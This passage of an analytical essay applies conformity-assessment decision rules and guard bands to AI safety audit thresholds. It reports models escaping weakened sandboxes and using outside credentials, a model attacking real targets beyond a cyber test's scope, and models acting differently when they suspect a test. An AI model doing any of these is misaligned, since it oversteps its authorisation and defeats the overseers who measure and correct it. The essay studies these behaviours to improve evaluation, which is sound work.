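Searching for the most dangerous configuration biases the result upward instead. The search is reasonable, since an attacker would do the same, but the highest of the 10 measured rates would average about 4.0%.

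The solution is to choose the configuration with one set of data and measure its rate with another. The Network calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability testing. As a starting point, it suggests using a handful of items for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final result, but says the absolute number of items matters more than these percentages.

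In the worked example, the suggested split would keep 150 of the 500 prompts for the final result, raising the standard uncertainty of the flagged rate for all similar prompts from 0.57 to 1.05 points. If 50 prompts are enough for tuning, using the other 450 for the final result would give an uncertainty of 0.61 points. An evaluator who is interested only in these 500 prompts can instead rerun the chosen configuration on all of them with new seeds, because new random draws remove the advantage that configuration gained by chance.

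The report should also state how many configurations the evaluator tried before choosing one, and why they rejected the others. Preregistration, which means settling the method before collecting the data, makes this record more credible. Even an unbiased violation rate applies only to the chosen configuration. A developer might test 10 system prompts and report a new measurement of the safest one, but customers will get that rate only if the product uses the same prompt.

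## Whether an audit threshold can be applied to variable behaviour

Suppose a regulator permits a violation rate of up to 5%, and the evaluator in the worked example reports 3.0% ± 2.0 percentage points. The estimate is below the threshold, but the true rate might not be. Laboratories face the same problem when they check a food sample or a measuring instrument against its specification. They use a decision rule, fixed in advance, to turn a result and its uncertainty into pass, fail or undecided.

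### Decision rules and their risks

JCGM's 2012 guide to conformity assessment distinguishes the tolerance limit, which is the highest permitted true value, from the acceptance limit, which is the highest measured value that counts as a pass. The margin between them is the guard band. Three common rules put the acceptance limit in different places:

- Under simple acceptance, the two limits are the same, so a measured rate of 4.9% passes a 5% limit. If the measured rate is almost exactly 5%, the chance of a wrong verdict is about 50%.
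- Under guarded acceptance, the acceptance limit is below the tolerance limit. A pass is then strong evidence that the true rate is low enough.
- Under guarded rejection, the acceptance limit is above the tolerance limit, so a fail is strong evidence that the true rate is too high. JCGM's example is a speed limit of 100 km/h and a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. Police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue tickets only from 107 km/h.

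An auditor can mistakenly pass a model whose true rate is above the limit (false acceptance) or fail one whose true rate is within it (false rejection). JCGM calls the probabilities of these mistakes the consumer's risk and the producer's risk, respectively, after the party each mistake usually harms. For a given measurement, a guard band can reduce one risk only by increasing the other.

The verdict can be more than pass or fail. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories, also describes a rule with four outcomes. A result below the limit but inside the guard band is a "conditional pass", and a result within the same distance above the limit is a "conditional fail".

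### The worked result against two limits

If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the probability that the true rate is within a limit T is

Φ((T − y) / u)

where y is the measured rate, u is its standard uncertainty, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the mean. In the worked example, y is 3.03% before rounding and u is 0.99 percentage points. For a 5% limit, z is 1.99, so there is about a 2% chance that the true rate is above the limit. For a 4% limit, z is 0.98 and the chance is about 16%.

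The model would pass under simple acceptance in both cases. Guarded acceptance is stricter, and the result depends on the width of the guard band. With a 5% limit and a guard band of 1.645u, which keeps the risk of false acceptance below 5%, the acceptance limit is 3.4% and the model passes. With a guard band of 2u, which keeps the risk below 2.3%, the acceptance limit is 3.02% and the model exceeds it by 0.01 percentage points. The model would pass if the auditor rounded both figures to 3.0% before comparing them, so the rule also has to specify how to round.

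Anyone choosing between these rules after seeing the result could decide the verdict, so ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before the measurement.

The table gives the chance that a model passes a single test with a 5% limit, assuming that the standard uncertainty is always 0.99 points.

| True violation rate | Simple acceptance | Guard band of 1.645u | Guard band of 2u |
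|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.9% | 92% | 85% |
| 3% | 98% | 65% | 51% |
| 4% | 84% | 26% | 16% |
| 5% | 50% | 5% | 2% |
| 6% | 16% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

When a measurement is imprecise, a guard band can fail models that are well within the limit. With a guard band of 1.645u, a model with a true rate of 3% fails about a third of the time. Halving the standard uncertainty would raise the acceptance limit to 4.2% and the model's chance of passing to 99%. A developer with a fairly safe model therefore has a good reason to pay for a more precise test.

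### What the percentages assume

The 2% chance of exceeding the 5% limit depends on the shape of the distribution. If the evaluator does the calculation on the log-odds scale, the chance is about 6%, which is too high for a rule that tolerates a 5% risk. The two methods give similar answers near the middle of the distribution but differ in the upper tail, which determines the verdict.

It also depends on the uncertainty budget, whose largest entry is a rough range for the serving stack. Narrowing that range from ±1.0 to ±0.5 points reduces the chance to under 1%, and widening it to ±2.0 points raises it to almost 10%. If the human labels used for the judge's correction contain mistakes, the estimate itself could be wrong.

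Finally, the formula assumes that the auditor knew very little about the model beforehand. If the last ten versions of the model all had violation rates near 1%, a true rate above 5% would be less likely than the formula implies. JCGM allows for such information and distinguishes the risk for one tested item from the average risk over many. An auditor whose clients mostly have rates far below the limit will rarely pass an unsafe model, even under simple acceptance.

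### The argument that there is nothing to compare

A sceptic might reject the whole exercise with the following argument:

1. An auditor can apply a threshold only to something that has a definite value.
2. A model that receives the same prompt twice may refuse once and comply once.
3. The model's safety therefore has no definite value, and the auditor has nothing to compare with the threshold.

JCGM's guide supports the first premise, since it covers only properties with an "essentially unique true value". The second premise is also true. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the threshold applies to the rate of a given kind of response, which can be definite even when individual responses vary. A coin, for example, has a definite probability of landing heads even though nobody can predict the next toss. Other branches of engineering routinely set limits on probabilities. *How Should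 AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that functional safety expresses acceptable risk as a target probability of dangerous failure.

The rate is well defined only if the test conditions are specified. If a regulator set a limit of 3.7% without specifying a temperature, the earlier model, with rates of 3.4% and 4.0% at two temperatures, would meet the limit at one and exceed it at the other. More testing could not settle whether the model complied. The sceptic is right about thresholds that leave out such conditions.

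Even when a model has a definite failure rate, that rate can be the wrong one to limit. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of yes-or-no outcomes, typically without confidence intervals. They propose multiplying each failure rate by how often people make that kind of request in real use. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku complied with 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 15.2% of requests for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. Requests for sexual content are also far more common, so their formula gives a difference in actual exposure of about 800-fold. (Their published table gives a smaller figure for sexual content, which doesn't match the formula.) A 5% limit on failures in a fixed set of prompts therefore doesn't limit how much harm the model does.

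### Anthropic's sandbox figures

Anthropic's tests of AI agents show how much a verdict can depend on the definition. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that the test has more than 1,700 scenarios and 26 sandboxes.

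*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a test that distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. The newest models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios but used what they found without reasonable authorisation in only 0.6% to 1.6%. With a 5% limit, all of them would fail on the first measure and pass on the last. The models reached outside 68% to 96% less often when the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules, so a threshold would have to specify the prompt.

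In a comparison from earlier in November, the rate of using credentials or files from outside the sandbox was 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Claude Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). These figures probably come from Siren too, but they may not cover all of its scenarios.

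If each model did run about 1,700 independent scenarios, the 0.2-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 has a standard error of 0.6 points, so the test doesn't show which is safer. A gap that small would need about 60,000 scenarios per model to be statistically significant. Scenarios that share a sandbox are probably not fully independent, which makes this gap even less informative. The gap between either model and Mythos 5 is so large that even 30 scenarios per model would have revealed it.

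Under simple acceptance with a limit of 3.2%, Mythos 5.2 would pass and Opus 5.5 would fail, although the data are insufficient to distinguish them. With a limit of 5% and a guard band of 2u, the acceptance limit would be about 4.1%, so both would pass. That calculation includes only the uncertainty from the number of scenarios. 杨 notes that Anthropic tested the models without the safeguards used in its products and warned against reading the results as real-world probabilities.

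### Limits of the form "never"

Some rules forbid an outcome altogether. A regulator might require that a model never explain how to make a nerve agent. A test can prove that a model has broken such a rule but can't prove that it will always keep it, because N safe responses are still compatible with a violation rate of about 3/N.

In a cybersecurity test by AISI, Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the rate is 11% to 35%. That interval is too wide to show whether the rate is above or below a limit of 20%, but a single violation is enough to break a rule that such actions must never happen.

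If auditors interpret "never" as no violations during the test, they give developers a reason to test less, because smaller tests are easier to pass. A model that breaks the rule once in 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of passing a test with 100 responses, a 37% chance with 1,000 and less than a 1% chance with 5,000.

A regulator can set the threshold as a maximum rate of violations and a level of confidence. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 independent responses without a violation. Setting a maximum rate doesn't have to mean permitting a few disasters, because the regulator can still require the developer to report and fix every violation, and use the rate only to decide how much testing is enough. If the tolerable rate is one in a billion, testing enough responses is impractical, and the case for safety has to rest on evidence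 about other safeguards, such as separate filters or restrictions on who can use the model.

### Attackers who retry

A model can meet a limit on its average violation rate and still produce a violation when someone asks the same question 100 times. To address this risk, the regulator can set the limit on the any-of-k rate, which is the chance of at least one violation in k attempts. This rate is as well defined as the average, but the same percentage is a much stricter limit when applied to it. If all prompts were equally risky, an any-of-100 limit of 5% would require a violation rate of about 0.05% per response.

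The worked example would fail a 5% limit even at 10 attempts, because its any-of-10 rate was 12% under the earlier assumptions. That rate still includes the judge's false alarms, so people would have to check the flagged responses before the auditor could rely on it.

An any-of-k rate also assumes that the attacker sends the same prompt each time and that nobody intervenes. Real attackers change their wording, which probably makes them more successful, while a provider may notice the attempts and close the account. The threshold should therefore specify the number of attempts, what the attacker may change and which safeguards are active. An audit can still apply such a threshold, although it will be more expensive.

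### Deployment on another stack

A model that passes on one serving stack may not pass on another. The auditor can either include the variation between stacks in the uncertainty budget or limit the certificate to the tested stack, and the choice can change the verdict. If the certificate covers any correctly configured stack, the result in the worked example has a standard uncertainty of 0.99 points, and the model narrowly fails under the rule with a guard band of 2u. If the certificate covers only the tested stack, the standard uncertainty is 0.75 points, the acceptance limit rises to 3.5% and the model passes.

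Both verdicts are correct, but the narrower certificate doesn't cover copies of an open model that other people run with their own software.

The certificate also needs an expiry condition, because providers update their software. For example, it could lapse when a regular check with reference prompts shows a significant change, or when the provider announces a new model version, numerical format or inference engine.

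### Rerunning until the result passes

Random variation lets a developer cheat by repeating a test and publishing only the best result. If the limit is 5%, a model with a true violation rate of 6% has a 16% chance of passing a single test under simple acceptance, given the worked example's uncertainty. Its chance of passing at least one of 10 independent tests is 82%. A guard band of 1.645u reduces that chance to about 4%, but a model exactly at the 5% limit would still have a 40% chance of passing at least one of the 10 tests.

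A narrow fail is especially easy to reverse by rerunning the evaluation. The result in the worked example missed the stricter acceptance limit by 0.01 points, while the random draw of responses alone has a standard uncertainty of 0.23 points. A rerun with the same prompts, judge and stack but new seeds would pass about half the time, even though the model would be no safer.

*Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements*, from the British standards body BSI, covers how to check a measured result against a limit but gives no rules for inconclusive results, so auditors have to write their own. A reasonable rule would fix the number of tests in advance, require the developer to disclose all of them, and base the verdict on the combined data. If the developer has two separate chances to pass, the auditor can keep the total risk of false acceptance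 at 5% by widening the guard band for each test from 1.645u to 1.96u.

A developer who has changed the model is entitled to a new test. The auditor should use new prompts for it, because training the model to refuse the prompts it failed could lower the measured failure rate without making the model much safer on similar requests.

### Thresholds stated in words

Many of the most important thresholds are not numerical. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1, the threshold for help with making known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. Anthropic based this decision on a range of tests and on weaknesses that it believes limit the model's ability to replace scarce experts.

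The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not reached CB-2, but objects that outsiders do not know what result would have changed the verdict. In one exercise, graders estimated that experts without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce what participants did with Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that it is unclear how much higher this estimate would have to be. If each model is only slightly more capable than the one before, each decision can look reasonable while the threshold drifts.

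Even with a number, a decision rule would still be needed. The Opus 5.5 system card also says that Anthropic's internal measures don't show a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. According to Mowshowitz, the research organisation METR later estimated the acceleration of AI research at Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly up to 3 times. If the limit is a factor of 2, an estimate of 1.9 passes under simple acceptance but would clearly fail under guarded acceptance. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that it had not crossed this threshold. Part of such a dispute is about whether uncertainty should count in the developer's favour, which better measurement alone can't settle.

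If a developer cancels a release because the model deceived its testers too often, outsiders also need to see the limit, the measured rate and the uncertainty. Without all three, they can't tell whether the model exceeded the limit by a wide margin or narrowly exceeded a cautious one.

Even when a judgement can't sensibly be reduced to one percentage, a company can write down in advance which observations would count as crossing a threshold, who decides, and what happens if the experts disagree. Song and colleagues note that thresholds often rely on measurable indicators, such as the results of model evaluations, and suggest that even competitors might benefit from sharing them. Keeping old versions of a threshold public would also help. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons. There may be good reasons for such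 updates, but readers need to see whether a model would have passed under the previous wording.

### Models that suspect a test

A threshold is hardest to defend if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. Repeating the test or widening the guard band to match the scatter between runs would not help, because the error affects every run in the same way.

There is evidence that current models act on suspicions that they are being tested. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema (2026) reports these results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and argues that Anthropic has given little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

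The size of the effect could determine whether a model meets the limit, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the model in the worked example suspected a test in 43% of its responses and never broke the rule in those cases. The measured rate of 3.0% would then come entirely from the other 57%, where the rate would be 3.0 / 0.57, or 5.3%. If users' requests never arouse suspicion, the rate in real use could also be 5.3%, which is above the 5% limit. This calculation is pessimistic, and its 43% figure comes from a different kind of test.

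A model may also behave worse in a test than in normal use if it believes nothing is real. AISI investigated the incident in which Mythos 5 acted against real people during a cybersecurity test. The model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of a simulation. However, it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

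This suggests that the auditor should count every violation, whether or not the model suspected it was being tested, but not rely fully on a low violation rate until someone has estimated the effect of suspicion. One way is to compare violation rates in transcripts with and without signs of suspicion, although obviously dangerous prompts may cause both more suspicion and more refusals. Comparing test results with a sample of real use would be better, if the developer and privacy rules allow it. Until the effect has been estimated, a pass covers only the model's behaviour under test conditions. This is the most serious of the objections to thresholds, and there is no standard correction for it yet.

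### Who should bear the doubt

JCGM's guide treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision because it depends on the consequences of being wrong. ILAC says that the people who receive a verdict carry the risk, since they specify the decision rule. This works for a factory that sends its gauges to a laboratory, but less well for AI, where the customer who pays for an audit is often the developer and the people whom a false acceptance would harm have no part in the contract. A developer who chooses simple acceptance is therefore choosing how much risk those people bear.

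For severe harms, the developer should therefore bear the doubt, so release should require guarded acceptance. The developer can also reduce the doubt by paying for more prompts, more human labels or tests on more stacks. If a regulator wants to fine a company or publicly accuse it of breaking a limit, guarded rejection is fairer, for the same reason that police don't issue tickets at 101 km/h. A regulator can use both rules together. With a 5% limit and guard bands of 1.645u, the developer in the worked example could release the model at a measured rate of 3.4% or less and be fined only above 6.6%. Between the two, the developer would have to collect more data or add safeguards.

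The same guard band does not suit every rule. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, so in the rest a crude joke and a recipe for a weapon could count equally towards the same rate. It makes more sense to set separate limits, with simple acceptance for minor violations and a wide guard band for violations that could kill people.

Wide safety margins can harm users as well as developers. Anthropic adopted what it called a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks for Opus 5.5 while it worked to reduce false alarms from its classifiers. In the meantime, some people presumably had harmless requests refused. A wide margin at the audit stage can likewise delay the release of a model that is safer than the one it would replace.

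If the guard band is based on the developer's own uncertainty budget, leaving out a source of uncertainty makes the test easier to pass. For example, omitting the serving stack reduces the standard uncertainty from 0.99 to 0.75 points, which raises the acceptance limit from 3.4% to 3.8%. According to ILAC, the World Anti-Doping Agency avoids this problem by calculating the guard band from the maximum uncertainty it permits, so the band is the same for every laboratory. A regulator could do the same for safety tests and reject any result with an uncertainty above that maximum.

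Capping the uncertainty can also make simple acceptance easier to defend. In one of ILAC's examples, the customer accepts that rule only if the expanded uncertainty is less than a third of the tolerance limit. For a 5% limit, the cap would be about 1.7 points. The worked result has an expanded uncertainty of 2.0 points, which exceeds the cap, but limiting the certificate to the tested stack would reduce it to 1.5 points.

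Regulators should also check that nobody adds the same margin twice. The limits in some technical standards already include an allowance for typical measurement uncertainty, and ILAC says a further guard band is then generally unnecessary. If a regulator thinks 8% is tolerable but writes 5% into the rule to be safe, a guard band lowers the acceptance limit further, to 3.4%. Publishing the 8% and the margin separately is clearer, because the margin can then shrink as measurements improve.

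### Outside auditors and their independence

An outside auditor can confirm that a company has a safety team and follows its procedures without measuring any violation rates in the model's behaviour. If the audit includes limits on behaviour, each limit needs stated measurement conditions, a decision rule and a policy on repeated tests.

The auditor's independence is a separate concern. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR discloses all this, and its conclusions about the model's ability to do AI research were qualitative judgements, not verdicts against a numerical limit. But in an audit with a threshold, a small wording change could turn a "conditional pass" into a "pass". Auditors can protect themselves by publishing the decision rule before the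 test begins and the measured rate with its full uncertainty budget afterwards, so that anyone can check whether the verdict follows from them.
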